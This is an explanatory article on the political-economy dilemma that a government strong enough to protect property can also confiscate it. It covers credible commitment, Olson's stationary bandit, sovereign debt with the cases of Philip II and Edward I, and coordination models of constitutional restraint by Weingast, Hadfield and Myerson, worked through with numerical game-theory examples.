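# The dilemma of a state that protects property and can confiscate it

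## The argument and its terms

The fundamental political dilemma is a problem in political economy that arises because a government able to protect property can also confiscate it. To make people honour contracts and leave each other's belongings alone, a government must be able to impose losses on those who refuse, and it can use the same power to take the belongings for itself. If people expect that, they invest less, and the country ends up poorer, often along with its government. The problem bears on why some states grow rich while others with similar laws on paper do not.

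An *enforcer* is anyone who can make others keep agreements and respect property by imposing losses on those who do not. In nearly all the literature the enforcer is a state or its ruler, but an AI system with enough control over other agents' assets would also meet the definition. *Confiscation* means taking property, or changing the terms on which someone holds it or owes it, without the owner's consent or full compensation. Many economists call this "expropriation."

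The political scientist Barry Weingast addressed this dilemma in *The Economic Role of Political Institutions* (1992), while China and the former Soviet Union were both reforming planned economies. He argued that China's reforms had gone better partly because China had secured a suitable political basis for them. In the published version (1995), he wrote that any government strong enough to protect property and enforce contracts is also strong enough to confiscate its citizens' wealth, a statement that later writers repeat. A thriving market therefore needs a credible limit on the state's power to confiscate as well as good economic policy. Weingast proposed federalism, the division of power between levels of government, as a way to provide that limit.

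He had already worked on the question with the economic historian Douglass North. In *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989), North and Weingast asked of the state, given its advantage in coercion, "what prevents it from using violence to extract all the surplus?" The surplus is whatever people produce beyond what it takes to keep them producing. A ruler could hardly give up the advantage in coercion, since, as they noted, late medieval and early modern rulers who lost it soon lost power.

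Their case was England, and the events of 1688–89 recur throughout the debate. The Stuart kings, who came to the throne in 1603, quarrelled with Parliament over money for decades. Charles I lost a civil war and was executed. The victors abolished the monarchy, but the governments they tried in its place failed, and the Stuarts returned in 1660. In the 1680s the Crown rewrote the charters of many boroughs that elected members of Parliament, to shut out the opposition party, the Whigs. Only one of the 104 members those boroughs then elected was a Whig. But James II, a Catholic, later turned against his own supporters too, and they joined his opponents. In November 1688 the Dutch prince William of Orange, husband of James's daughter Mary, landed with an army, and James fled to France. Parliament gave the throne to William and Mary jointly and set conditions on royal power, including that the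 Crown could not raise taxes without Parliament's consent. This made Parliament a *veto player*, a person or body whose agreement is needed to change a rule. The change of monarch and the settlement with Parliament are together called the *Glorious Revolution*. North and Weingast argued that it made the government's promises believable, but historians have since contested that reading.

### Older statements of the problem

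In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes argued that agreements need an enforcer, because "covenants, without the sword, are but words". He thought that where people had no common power to fear, robbery had been an honourable trade. His remedy was to give all power to one man or one assembly. In his account, property begins with this sovereign, who sets the rules for which goods each subject may enjoy.

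Hobbes saw that subjects might fear such a power, but he held that the power in every form of government, if it is "perfect enough to protect them, is the same". He argued that rulers have a reason to hold back, because a ruler's strength lies in the vigour of the subjects, and no king can be rich whose subjects are poor. (The economist Mancur Olson later used the term *encompassing interest* for the stake a ruler has in subjects' output when the ruler takes a regular share of it.) Hobbes admitted that a monarch may strip a subject of everything he has to enrich a favourite or a flatterer, and that this is a great and unavoidable drawback. But he added that assemblies do it too, and he judged civil war to be far worse.

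John Locke argued in a book published in 1689 that good laws between neighbours do not make a man's property secure if whoever rules them can take what he likes. He said defenders of absolute monarchy suppose people are foolish enough to guard against polecats and foxes but think it safe to be devoured by lions. Part of his objection was that the power to command does not include a right to property. A general may order a soldier up to the mouth of a cannon and hang him for refusing, but has no right to a penny of the soldier's money. Locke also argued that members of an assembly who later go home and live under their own laws have less to gain from plunder than a king or a permanent assembly.

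A century later James Madison described both halves of the problem in *Federalist 51*, his defense of the proposed American constitution. The framers of a government must "first enable the government to control the governed" and then "oblige it to control itself". He considered dependence on the people the main control, and wanted rival offices as a further precaution. Madison presented the two tasks as consecutive steps, but on Weingast's account they conflict, because the second must restrain whatever strength the first gives the government.

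### What an enforcer can do and what it will do

People who invoke the dilemma often conflate the *capacity claim*, that the state can confiscate property, with the *incentive claim*, that it will.

The capacity claim nearly follows from the nature of enforcement. An officer who can carry off a debtor's silver to pay a creditor can carry the same silver to the treasury. But power over a single debtor, while everyone else approves or does not intervene, is not yet power over all owners at once. Charles I could jail people who refused to lend to him, but unlike the kings of France and Spain, he had no standing army. North and Weingast think his opponents would probably have failed if he had had one. Even so, an enforcer that can only take from owners one at a time has ample capacity against any one of them.

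The incentive claim is much less secure, and North and Weingast do not hold it in its general form. A ruler who gives subjects some security can often collect more revenue than one who seizes property at random. But North and Weingast worry that a ruler may have every reason to strike such a bargain and later have good reason to break it. A king who borrows at interest has a motive to repay only as long as he cares about future loans from the same lenders. Edward I of England had the power to confiscate the wealth of the Jews before he did so in the late thirteenth century. By then he needed them less, because Italian merchants had begun to operate on a larger scale and could lend to him instead.

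War can have the same effect. Economists describe patience with a *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the value today of a payoff one period ahead. A patient ruler's is close to 1. A king who may not survive the year has a low one, and the prospect of cheap credit ten years on will not hold him to much. (Formal models of a ruler's promise turn largely on this number.)

The two claims need different answers. Hobbes answers the incentive claim by saying that kings draw their strength from prosperous subjects, though his own example of the greedy favourite shows the limits of that answer. Disarming the king would answer the capacity claim, but it would also leave the merchant with nobody to make his debtors pay.

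### Harm where nobody takes anything

The risk of confiscation can do damage even if nothing is confiscated. Suppose a workshop costs £100 to build and will bring in £120, but the builder thinks there is a one in five chance that the Crown will take the whole £120. He can expect £96 back on average, so he does not build. The break-even chance is one in six for a builder who cares only about the average return, and lower for a more cautious one. The Crown has taken nothing and may never have meant to, but the £20 of new wealth is not created, and the treasury loses the tenth of it that it would have collected.

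Suspicion harms an honest ruler who cannot prove his honesty, as well as his subjects. A ruler may therefore gain by becoming unable to confiscate property, because only then will people build things that he can tax.

North and Weingast conclude that the same rules have different economic effects when a sovereign can easily revise them than when he cannot change them. Reading the statutes would not reveal this difference. A list of past seizures is not much better, since a short list may mean that property is safe or that owners have learned to keep little within the ruler's reach. People's voluntary choices are more informative, so North and Weingast looked for evidence in the market for government loans, where lenders can refuse.

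### Forms of confiscation

Outright seizure is the plainest form of confiscation. In 1640 the English government took £130,000 of bullion that private merchants had placed in the Tower of London for safety, driving a number of them into bankruptcy. A milder form was purveyance, an ancient royal right to take goods for public purposes. The Crown's agents paid well below market prices for the goods, which saved the king about £40,000 a year in the 1620s.

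In a forced loan, the owner must lend money in return for a promise of repayment. The early Stuarts borrowed mostly this way. They raised £111,891 in 1604–05, nominally for one year, and still owed £20,363 of it in December 1609. They did not repay a 1617 loan of just under £100,000 until 1628. When leading subjects refused to contribute to the loan of 1626, the Crown imprisoned them or pressed them into service abroad. North and Weingast observe that such loans came to look more and more like taxes, but the king did not need Parliament's consent for them.

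A ruler can default on a voluntary loan. The confiscation comes after the lender has agreed, when the ruler pays late, pays less than was owed or does not pay. A forced loan may still be repaid in full. The Stuarts forced people to lend and then defaulted. The difference between voluntary and forced loans matters for measuring trust, because only a willing lender's terms show what that lender expected.

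A ruler can also reduce the value of property without taking it, by changing the rules after the owner has paid. James I offered the hereditary title of baronet for £1,095 and promised to sell only a fixed number. By 1614 he had raised £90,000. He then cut the price and sold more than he had promised, and by 1622 a baronetcy cost £220. The first buyers kept their titles, but the titles were no longer as rare as the king had promised. The Crown did more economic harm by selling monopolies over established trades, such as soap and starch, to people who had not built up those trades. North and Weingast reckon that at the margin this was considerably worse than a 100 per cent tax on profits. Such a tax would take everything a business earned but leave the owner the value of his investment, whereas a monopoly granted to someone else destroyed that value too.

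Ordinary taxation by known rules also takes property, backed by force and without requiring each taxpayer's personal agreement. It falls outside the definition of confiscation because of how the literature treats consent. Locke held that the majority, directly or through representatives, could consent on each owner's behalf. The distinction also has an economic reason, since an owner who knows the rate in advance can allow for it. If the builder of the workshop expects to pay only a tenth of his £20 gain, he expects to keep £18, so he builds.

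The line between taxation and confiscation is not sharp. When an assembly steeply raises the tax rate on workshops after they are built, the builder is about as badly off as the early baronets, and a man with no vote may well doubt that the assembly consented on his behalf. Still, the English settlement would make little sense without some such line. Parliament agreed after 1688 to provide the Crown with enough tax revenue, and North and Weingast count this among the things that made property safer, since a solvent king had less reason to seize bullion.

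### Promises that bind an enforcer

A *credible commitment* is a promise that others believe because the promiser will be unable or unwilling to break it. North and Weingast say a ruler can make one either by building a record of responsible behaviour or by coming under rules that leave no room for breaking the promise. They say they have very seldom observed the first, because the need for money eventually undermined it. In their view, institutions supplement reputation and are useful precisely in those emergencies when the ruler does not value a good reputation enough to keep the promise.

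Hobbes thought no one could hold the enforcer to the rules. If subjects accuse the sovereign of breaking an agreement, no judge stands above both sides, so they are back to settling the dispute by force. If an assembly has the power to limit the king, then the assembly is the real sovereign, and the same problem arises with it, as it would with any guardian placed over a ruler.

If there is a way out, it is a *self-enforcing limit*, one that the powerful party obeys out of its own interest without a higher authority compelling it. North and Weingast argue that a constitution must be self-enforcing to work, meaning that the main parties must still have a reason to keep the bargain after they have made it. A written list of rights is not enough unless the ruler would lose more than he could gain by breaking it. In England, they argue, rulers were deterred partly by the memory of two kings whom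 their subjects had removed, and the settlement of 1689 made clear what sort of conduct might get William's successors removed too.

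## Why a ruler's promise not to confiscate may fail

A ruler may lose his reasons for keeping a promise once his subjects have acted on it, because they must spend their money first and he then decides what to take. Economists study this problem as a game by setting out who chooses when, what each can do, and what each ends up with.

### A single investment

Suppose a clothier can spend 100 on wool and wages to make cloth worth 160 by the end of the year. If she does, the ruler can either tax her 30 or seize all the cloth.

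| What happens | Clothier's gain | Ruler's gain |
|---|---|---|
| She does not invest | 0 | 0 |
| She invests and he taxes | 30 | 30 |
| She invests and he seizes | −100 | 160 |

Solving such a game starts with the last decision. When the ruler chooses, the cloth is already in the warehouse, and he compares 160 from seizing it with 30 from the tax. If this is the only year that matters to him, he seizes it. The clothier can foresee this, so she keeps her 100 and neither of them gains anything. If the ruler could bind himself to the tax, each would gain 30, so his freedom to seize the cloth costs them 30 each. A more solemn promise would not help, because it would not change the amounts he compares.

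*Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?* (Acemoglu 2002) analyzes a game with the same order of moves. In this version, subjects who expect the ruler to take everything turn to less productive work that he cannot tax, so the country still produces something, but less than it could. Private parties who could both gain from a deal would usually make one. Acemoglu argues that the ruler and his subjects do not because private deals rely on the state to enforce contracts, and nobody can make the state enforce one against itself. The subjects cannot buy the ruler out either, because once he has given up power, he cannot make them pay the pension they promised him.

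### The value of future taxes

Now let the same choice come round every year, and suppose that after one seizure nobody ever invests again. The ruler compares 160 today with 30 today and 30 in every later year. If his discount factor is *d*, next year's 30 is worth 30*d* to him now, the following year's is worth 30*d*², and the whole series adds up to 30/(1 − *d*). Writing T for the yearly tax and S for what he could seize, he does better by keeping his promise if

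T/(1 − *d*) ≥ S, which is the same as *d* ≥ 1 − T/S.

With these numbers, the threshold discount factor is 1 − 30/160, or 0.8125. A ruler with a discount factor of 0.95 values the future taxes at 600 and leaves the cloth alone, while one with a discount factor of 0.8 values them at 150 and seizes it. Any enforcer that values future income, whether a king or an AI system, faces the same comparison.

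A ruler's patience makes honest dealing possible but does not guarantee it. If clothiers expect seizure anyway, they do not invest, so he has no future taxes to lose and would seize whatever cloth he found. The promise may also fail if he can rob one clothier while the others keep investing, because he then loses only a thirtieth or a hundredth of his future taxes. And if everybody knows in which year his rule will end, they expect him to seize in that year, so nobody invests in it. He then has no reason to hold back the year before, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier year, back to the present.

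The size of the tax also matters because, as Acemoglu shows, a ruler must receive enough each year to make waiting worthwhile. The clothier would pay up to 60 and still invest, and at a tax of 60 the threshold drops to 0.625. A heavier tax can therefore make her cloth safer from seizure. If subjects have a good untaxed alternative, the ruler cannot tax them much, and the promise is harder to sustain. Acemoglu also finds that the promise may hold only if people invest less than would be best for the country, because greater output makes seizure more tempting.

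### War and patience

A ruler collects next year's tax only if he is still on the throne. Suppose his discount factor is 0.95 in peacetime, and a war cuts his chance of keeping the throne each year to 0.7. Next year's income is now worth 0.95 × 0.7 = 0.665 of this year's, and the future taxes are worth 30/0.335, or about 90. Since this is less than the 160 he can seize now, he confiscates, even though his character, the tax and the cloth have not changed. In the clothier's case, he breaks his promise once the yearly risk of losing the throne exceeds about 14.5 per cent. Acemoglu's model also multiplies the ruler's discount factor by his chance of keeping power.

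This calculation assumes that the danger goes on indefinitely. A king who expects the war to end within a year can expect future taxes worth 600 if he survives. Keeping the promise is then worth 30 + 0.665 × 600, or 429, so he keeps it. He would gain from seizure only if he expected the danger to last about five years, or a shorter time if the seized money bought troops that kept him on the throne. A war tax of 54 a year could also make the promise worth keeping in a long war, because the future taxes would be worth about 161 even to the endangered king, though the clothier's own gain would shrink to 6.

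North and Weingast thought the problem serious because early modern states were often at war and wars were growing more expensive. Even a king who is patient in most years may be a poor risk for an investor whose project takes twenty years to pay off, because the investor has to worry about the worst of those years.

In *Confiscation by the Ruler* (1992), the economist Yoram Barzel disputed the general rule that war makes a ruler discount the future more. A ruler may go to war because his enemy has weakened and he suddenly wants money badly, but he may also go to war because money has become plentiful. In the second case, Barzel expected him to discount the future less than before. He could not determine which case was more common in medieval England. His objection somewhat weakens the argument that every war threatens property, but it hardly applies to a king whose enemies are marching on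 his capital.

### The stationary bandit

If a ruler's patience protects property, a secure ruler should protect it to some extent even without legal limits. *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (Olson 1993) builds a theory of government on this idea. Olson had been reading about Feng Yu-hsiang, a warlord in 1920s China who taxed his territory heavily but used his army to suppress bandits. Most people there apparently much preferred him to the bandits, and Olson wondered why they would rather be robbed continuously than occasionally.

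A roving bandit takes everything, because whatever he leaves behind will go to the next bandit. People who expect him produce little, so there is little to steal. If he settles down, keeps other thieves out and takes a regular share, his victims know they can keep the rest, so they produce more and he collects more. He also gains by forbidding the murder of taxpayers and providing other things that raise output. Olson called him a *stationary bandit*, and thought that most governments of large populations had begun this way, through the self-interest of violent men and without agreement among the governed.

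The stationary bandit takes less than everything, but he raises the tax rate until a further increase would shrink output so much that he would collect less. If that rate is one third, he will spend a dollar on public works as long as it adds at least three dollars to national income, because he collects a third of the increase. By the same arithmetic, the last dollar he collects in tax costs the country three dollars of income.

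A ruling majority would stop raising taxes sooner than an autocrat. If its members earn a third of the country's market income, they would lose a dollar of their own earnings by collecting the last dollar an autocrat would take, on top of the tax lost on the smaller national income. In *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule*, McGuire and Olson (1996) proved that a majority with market earnings, acting in its own interest, always redistributes less to itself than an autocrat would. If its share of earnings is large enough, it redistributes nothing.

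Olson did not think an autocrat's subjects had secure property. The autocrat gains by seizing any asset that is worth more than the tax it will yield during the rest of his rule. A ruler who expected only five more years would take the clothier's 160, since five years of tax would bring in only 150. As his horizon shortens, which may happen because he falls ill or has no heir, he turns back into a roving bandit. His subjects cannot tell when that will happen, and no judge can hold him to his word.

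Olson suggested that for this reason subjects may be sincere when they shout "long live the king", and that they may gain from hereditary succession even though the king's son is very unlikely to be the ablest candidate. But an autocracy has trouble guaranteeing any succession. A body strong enough to install the next ruler could also remove the present one, so an absolute ruler cannot tolerate it. Olson said that there had never been a long, unbroken line of absolute rulers who respected their subjects' property and contracts.

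The theory also assumes that rulers want revenue. In *Are stationary bandits better?* (Marginal Revolution, 2006), the economist Tyler Cowen objected that real stationary bandits such as Stalin and Mao did not behave like profit-maximisers. Olson knew that dictators spend heavily on armies, prestige and conquest, but a ruler who wants money for conquest still has a reason to keep taxpayers productive. A ruler who wants to abolish private farming lacks that reason, so his patience does not protect farmers. In *The Investment Theory of Wars*, Wilke notes that the theory also makes war hardly a rational choice for an autocrat, which is hard to reconcile with how often autocrats have fought. When he added war to the model, Olson and McGuire's results held only in certain circumstances.

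### Why lenders might not trust a reputation

A lender to a king is in the clothier's position, since he parts with his money first. North and Weingast doubted that a king's wish to borrow again was enough to make him repay, partly because of work on the debts of poor countries in the 1980s. Bulow and Rogoff argued in *A Constant Recontracting Model of Sovereign Debt* (1989) that a defaulter can do without new loans by saving what he would have spent repaying the old ones. They had proved this in *Sovereign Debt* (1988).

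Suppose a king's debt rises and falls but never exceeds 100, and the interest rate is 10 per cent. When the debt reaches 100, he defaults and opens an account abroad. Whenever he would have repaid 20, he deposits 20, and whenever he would have borrowed the 20 again, he withdraws it. The account never falls below zero, because the debt would never have gone above 100. He has as much money available in a bad year as a king who keeps repaying, and he is 10 better off every year because he no longer pays interest on the 100. Lenders who foresee this will not lend to him.

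Bulow and Rogoff concluded that countries repay mainly because creditors can hurt them directly, for instance by seizing their exports or cutting off trade credit. They cited an estimate by Peruvian officials that evading such sanctions after a total default would cost Peru 10 to 15 per cent of the value of its trade. They acknowledged that reputation probably also had some influence. If they are right, a king's own subjects are in a worse position than foreign banks, because the subjects have no foreign court to turn to.

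The proof assumes that the defaulter has somewhere safe to put his money and that no lender offers him anything a rival could not. The second assumption makes it a weaker argument about clothiers than about bankers, because a clothier's work creates new wealth that a bank account cannot replace. A ruler who seizes 160 and lends it at 5 per cent earns 8 a year, whereas the tax would have brought him 30.

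In the medieval cases that North and Weingast cited, a ruler had less reason to keep his promise to one lender once he had another source of money. Veitch (1986), in *Repudiations and Confiscations by the Medieval State*, treated loans to kings as self-enforcing agreements in which the injured party's only remedy is to stop dealing with the other. According to North and Weingast's summary, he found that medieval rulers had strong reasons to build a good reputation and mostly did so, and that the major repudiations came when a second and usually richer source of money appeared. Examples include Edward I's treatment of the Jews and Philip IV of France's seizure of the wealth of the Templars, a crusading order that had become a major lender. By the time Philip seized it, Italian lenders had a large role in French royal finance.

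A taxpayer's threat to walk away is weaker when the ruler has another source of taxes. Suppose that the ruler with a discount factor of 0.95, who values the clothier's taxes at 600, could collect 25 of the lost 30 each year from newcomers, starting the year after a seizure. Their payments are worth 475 to him today. With the 160 he gains from the seizure, the total is 635, which is more than 600, so he robs her even though he is as patient as before.

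Barzel used the English case to explain both why the Crown protected Jews for so long and why it stopped. Jews came to England after the Norman Conquest of 1066. The Crown barred them from nearly every business with Christians except lending, and the Church forbade Christians to lend at interest. On one estimate, taxes on the Jews brought the king about £3,000 a year in the later twelfth century, perhaps a seventh of his revenue. If the king seized their loans, he could collect what borrowers owed, but the Church's rule would prevent him from making new loans at interest, and he would lose the tax. In Barzel's view, the king's protection was therefore self-enforcing as long as the tax was worth more than the loans.

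Italian lenders began operating in England in 1223 and were prominent by mid-century. In 1239 Henry III demanded a third of all the Jews' movable property, the first of a series of confiscatory taxes. The community was already impoverished when Edward I expelled it in 1290. Veitch cites a rough estimate that English Jews together had no more than £6,000 in the 1270s, when Italian merchants were buying over £23,000 of English wool in a typical year.

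The timing fits Barzel's account, though he admits that his evidence is patchy, and he could not explain why the Italians felt safe from the same treatment. The expulsion itself had other causes. Barzel thinks Edward gave way to anti-Semitic feeling, and Ovrut, in *Edward I and the Expulsion of the Jews*, attributes the decision to political and constitutional developments. Financial motives can explain why the Crown stopped protecting the Jews, but they explain less well why it expelled people who had little left to take.

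### Philip II and his bankers

Bankers kept lending to Philip II of Spain, who reigned from 1556 to 1598, even though he stopped payments four times, ran up debts worth 60 per cent of national output, and was at peace for about six months in 42 years. In *Lending to the Borrower from Hell*, Drelichman and Voth studied 438 of his short-term loan contracts from 1566 to 1600 to find out why.

They first ruled out that he found new dupes after each default. Bankers who had lent to him recently provided 91 per cent of his short-term borrowing in the seven years before the payment stop of 1575, and 89 per cent in the seven years after it. Nor did they find that sanctions had worked. Genoese bankers refused to move money to his army in Flanders, where troops mutinied in 1576 and sacked Antwerp. An earlier historian had argued that this forced the king to settle. But German and Spanish bankers moved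 money in their place, and the Crown shipped coin itself. Together, these brought Flanders about 1.25 million ducats a year during the stop, compared with 1.1 million a year in the four years before it.

Refusing to lend to Philip II did work. Genoese families supplied about two thirds of his short-term loans, often jointly, and held one another's collateral. A banker who lent to him anyway risked losing his collateral to the others. Outsiders stayed away because they expected the king to default on them too. Even the Fuggers of Augsburg, whom he had exempted from the payment stop, transferred money for him but would not lend. Philip found no replacement lenders, whereas Edward I had found Italians willing to deal with him. A ruler's promise can therefore hold even when there is a second source of money, if the new lenders fear the same treatment.

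Philip also lacked the safe account that Bulow and Rogoff's argument requires. Bankers could default on him, and one Genoese banker failed to return 300,000 ducats of his money. He needed to borrow because his revenue was erratic. Silver from the Americas made up 40 per cent of it in some years and almost nothing in others, while he had to pay his armies every year. His wars drained the treasury, but for most of the reign they took place far from Castile and did not threaten his throne, so they probably did little to make him care less about the future.

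Philip's defaults were also partial. He repaid 62 per cent on average after the 1575 stop and about 80 per cent after the last one, in 1596. Each default followed several years of low revenue. Grossman and Van Huyck, in *Sovereign Debt as a Contingent Claim*, distinguish excusable default, which lenders implicitly allow for when times are bad, from unjustified repudiation, which destroys trust. Drelichman and Voth consider Philip's defaults excusable and say that lending to him was profitable overall.

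Reputation could support heavy borrowing for decades, but the Genoese lenders had advantages that most subjects, such as a Castilian weaver, lacked. They were a small group who knew one another and could act together, and the king needed them repeatedly. North and Weingast name early modern Spain as an absolutist state whose unchecked power held back its growth, and the Genoese loans do not contradict this. The Stuarts, who relied on forced loans, did not build even this kind of relationship with financiers.

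Philip needed the approval of the Cortes, the assembly of the Castilian cities, to issue long-term bonds. He never rescheduled these bonds, though holders lost money if the tax behind a bond fell short. Álvarez-Nogal and Chamley explain in *Debt policy under constraints* that each town collected the taxes behind the bonds and deducted the interest due before sending the rest to the king. To default, he would have had to take that money back from the towns. The bankers also depended on this arrangement, because the king backed 86 per cent of his short-term borrowing between 1566 and 1575 with long-term bonds.

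Philip II's suspension of payments in 1575 may even have been aimed at the Cortes. According to Álvarez-Nogal and Chamley (2016), in *Philip II Against the Cortes and the Credit Freeze of 1575-1577*, the taxes that the cities had agreed to pay limited the crown's long-term debt, and the king wanted to raise that limit. When he stopped paying his Genoese lenders, credit froze across Castile, trade fairs closed and banks failed, while he legally protected the Genoese from their own creditors. He signed a settlement with them in December 1577, immediately after the cities agreed to double their payments.

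## How subjects, supporters and officials can restrain a ruler

Philip II's bankers could hold him to a bargain because they refused together to lend to him and he had nobody else to borrow from. A ruler depends on other people for much more than loans. He needs subjects to pay their taxes without a fight, supporters to defend him when a rival invades, and officials to seize a merchant's silver when he orders it. If enough of them refuse, he cannot confiscate much, even though no higher authority stops him. But refusing alone is dangerous and usually achieves nothing, so each person has to guess what the others will do.

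### A sovereign and two groups of citizens

Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, treated the protection of rights as a coordination problem, in which people would benefit from acting together but cannot be sure that others will join them. In his game, a sovereign decides whether to violate citizens' rights, and two groups of citizens then simultaneously decide whether to challenge him or acquiesce. Each group loses something by challenging him, and he can stay in power with the support of only one group, so he loses power only if both challenge him.

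Suppose, using invented numbers, that clothiers and landowners each keep 10 a year when the sovereign respects their property, and that he collects 4 in taxes. He can seize 5 from one group or from both. A challenge costs a group 1 whether or not it works. If both groups challenge him, they keep their property and he loses his throne and his income. The table lists what the clothiers, the landowners and the sovereign end up with, in that order.

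| How the groups respond | He robs both | He robs only the clothiers |
|---|---|---|
| Neither challenges him | 5, 5, 14 | 5, 10, 9 |
| Only the clothiers challenge him | 4, 5, 14 | 4, 10, 9 |
| Only the landowners challenge him | 5, 4, 14 | 5, 9, 9 |
| Both challenge him | 9, 9, 0 | 9, 9, 0 |

When the ruler robs both the landowners and the clothiers, each group does best by copying the other. If the landowners challenge him, the clothiers get 9 by joining in and 5 by staying quiet. If the landowners stay quiet, the clothiers get 4 by challenging him and 5 by staying quiet too. Joint resistance and joint submission are therefore both equilibria, meaning that neither group would gain by changing its choice alone.

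The sovereign runs less risk if he robs only the clothiers. The landowners keep 10 if they do nothing and 9 if they help the clothiers resist, so they do nothing. The clothiers can foresee this and therefore don't spend 1 on a challenge that would fail. The sovereign could also give the landowners 2 of the 5 he steals. They would then have 12, compared with 10 if he stole nothing.

The landowners may still help if they think they could be next. Suppose everyone expects that if the landowners abandon the clothiers now, neither group will ever help the other again and the sovereign will rob both every year. Abandoning the clothiers brings the landowners 10 this year and 5 in every later year. Helping brings them 9 this year and 10 in every later year, under a successor who has seen what happened. They do better by helping if their discount factor is above 1/6, or above 3/8 if the sovereign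 offers them the bribe of 2. A sovereign who expects this response leaves both groups alone, and neither has to mount a challenge.

The landowners might instead expect a share of the plunder every year. This would bring them 12 a year rather than 10, and they would not give it up however patient they were. Either pattern can last as long as people expect it to.

Weingast thought citizens would find it hard to agree by themselves to protect one another, because their situations differ. Suppose the king doubles a levy on cloth in wartime. The clothiers call it robbery and the landowners call it necessity, so the landowners do not help the clothiers resist. If the two groups had publicly agreed beforehand that any levy without a vote of the assembly is a violation, they would only have to check whether the assembly had voted, even if they disagreed about the war.

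A constitution can supply a public line of this kind. It has no force of its own, but it changes what each group expects of the other, and the sovereign obeys it because he expects them to resist together if he does not. (North and Weingast's idea that the removal of James II served as a warning to later kings relies on the same reasoning.)

### Law enforced by refusing to deal

Weingast later worked with Gillian Hadfield, a scholar of law and economics, on what public rules must be like for people to act on them together. The model in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* (Hadfield and Weingast 2014) has one seller and two buyers who trade repeatedly, though they note that the seller could equally be a sovereign and the buyers his citizens. The seller can sometimes gain by cheating a buyer, and a buyer can punish him only by refusing to trade with him for one period. If cheating gains him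 15 and each buyer's boycott costs him 10 (again, invented numbers), he will be deterred only if both buyers boycott him.

The two buyers disagree about what counts as cheating, don't know each other's opinions, and cannot directly arrange a boycott. They therefore need a person or body to state publicly which conduct is acceptable and which is punishable. That person or body needs no soldiers, because the buyers do the punishing. A buyer who joins a boycott on the other's behalf gives up a period's trade. She will do that only if the published rules forbid the things she objects to often enough to make it worthwhile, even though they will never match her opinion exactly.

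Rules enforced by a boycott must serve the interests of everyone whose help the boycott needs. Hadfield and Weingast call this *universality*, though they limit it in a footnote to people who are essential to enforcement. If two large wool merchants can ruin a dishonest seller by themselves, the rules don't have to serve weavers. The Jews of thirteenth-century England had become inessential in roughly this sense once Edward I could borrow from Italians.

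The other requirements arise because a buyer, before she gives up trade, has to know how the rules classify what the seller did and be confident that the other buyer has reached the same answer. The rules must therefore be public, clear and consistent, and somebody must make the final decision in doubtful cases, as the Law Speaker did in medieval Iceland. The buyer gives up trade now for protection later, so she must also expect the rules to stay much the same.

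No published list can cover every trick a seller might invent, so the rules must be general enough for a buyer to predict how they will apply to a new one. Whoever applies them must reason from the rules without favoring friends or private interests. When a new case comes up, the buyer needs a chance to present her evidence, and the judge needs to give reasons in public so that the other buyer learns the same thing from the decision.

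Besides making her own prediction, a buyer must expect the other buyer to make the same one and the seller to know that they both will. Hadfield and Weingast conclude that such a system can tolerate much less uncertainty than any single buyer could. A small doubt about what others think the rule means can stop a boycott that both buyers privately favour.

The legal philosopher Lon Fuller drew up a similar list in 1964 by asking what distinguishes government by rules from arbitrary power. Hadfield and Weingast derive theirs from the practical needs of people who have to punish violators themselves. They think earlier models of law as a coordination device left these features out and would fit a consistent dictatorship just as well.

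If law can work this way, no single party needs to hold all the power to enforce it. A court without soldiers can declare who broke an agreement, and merchants can punish him by refusing to trade with him. The court cannot seize the merchants' goods, and no single merchant can do much harm to the others. Hadfield and Weingast give ancient Athens, medieval Iceland, the merchants of medieval Europe and gold-rush California as examples of legal order without a central force. They also suspect that the rule of law cannot last if its only enforcer is a state agency with a monopoly on force. But they say they do not yet know how to build a legal order without a central force where none exists.

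A king is also harder to boycott than a seller. A buyer who stays away keeps her money, whereas a subject who refuses to pay a tax may lose both his goods and his liberty. Charles I, for example, imprisoned people who refused to lend him money. But a king needs others to make arrests and fight his battles, and they are in a stronger position than taxpayers to restrain him.

### Supporters who can judge their leader together

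A leader who wants power has to promise rewards to the people who fight for him, but once he has won he may prefer to keep the money. In *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, Myerson (2008) modelled this with an island whose ruler collects a steady revenue. Challengers arrive at random, and the ruler needs captains to defeat them. The captains' reward comes after the battle.

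In Myerson's numerical example, the revenue is 90 a year, a challenger arrives every five years on average, fighting costs each captain 5, and everyone discounts future income at 5 per cent a year. If the ruler and each of his rivals have 30 captains, the ruler has an even chance in every battle, and a captain will fight only if he expects to receive 2.5 a year while the ruler stays in power. The ruler therefore pays his captains 75 a year in total and keeps 15. Allowing for the risk of defeat, that income is worth 100 to him today.

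If the ruler pays nobody, he keeps the whole 90 until the next challenger arrives and overthrows him, which is worth 360 to him. The 30 captains therefore can't protect their pay by all threatening to stay at home next time. They can foresee this, so they will not fight for him in the first place. Myerson calls captains who can make only this threat a *weak court*. In a *strong court*, the ruler falls as soon as the captains lose confidence in him. He then gains nothing by cheating, so he pays them, and they can safely support him.

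An *absolute* leader, in Myerson's sense, deals with each captain separately, and the captains do not find out how he treats the others. He can quietly stop paying some of them while the rest still believe they belong to a larger army. The captains know he would gain by this, which limits how many he can recruit. In the example, he cannot raise any force once his rivals have more than about 12 captains. The limit is about 16 for a leader with a weak court and about 38 for one with a strong court. When leaders with strong courts compete, they settle at 30 captains each, and the other kinds of leader cannot recruit anybody against them.

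A leader may therefore want his supporters to be able to remove him, for much the same reason that a ruler may want to be unable to seize a clothier's cloth. But the leader needs this limit on his power before he can gain power.

A ruler who is unlikely to be challenged has less to fear from a weak court. With even odds in battle, Myerson's formula implies that he can credibly promise his captains at most 40 per cent of his revenue if a challenger comes every five years, and about 14 per cent if one comes every fifty. Olson expected a secure ruler to treat taxpayers better because he wants their future taxes. But security also gives him less reason to pay the soldiers who put him in power, unless they can also depose him.

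Myerson calls the standards that a leader must meet to keep his supporters' trust his *personal constitution*. It need not protect anybody except those supporters. If the courtiers regard a merchant as an outsider, the ruler can rob him without losing their confidence. Supporters may also come to see other acts as betrayals, including a breach of the written constitution. Myerson thinks they are most likely to see a breach this way when the leader has proclaimed his obedience to the written constitution all along. He uses this to explain why new democracies are fragile. If a politician built up a following through private violence or stolen public funds, his followers will not be shocked if he continues.

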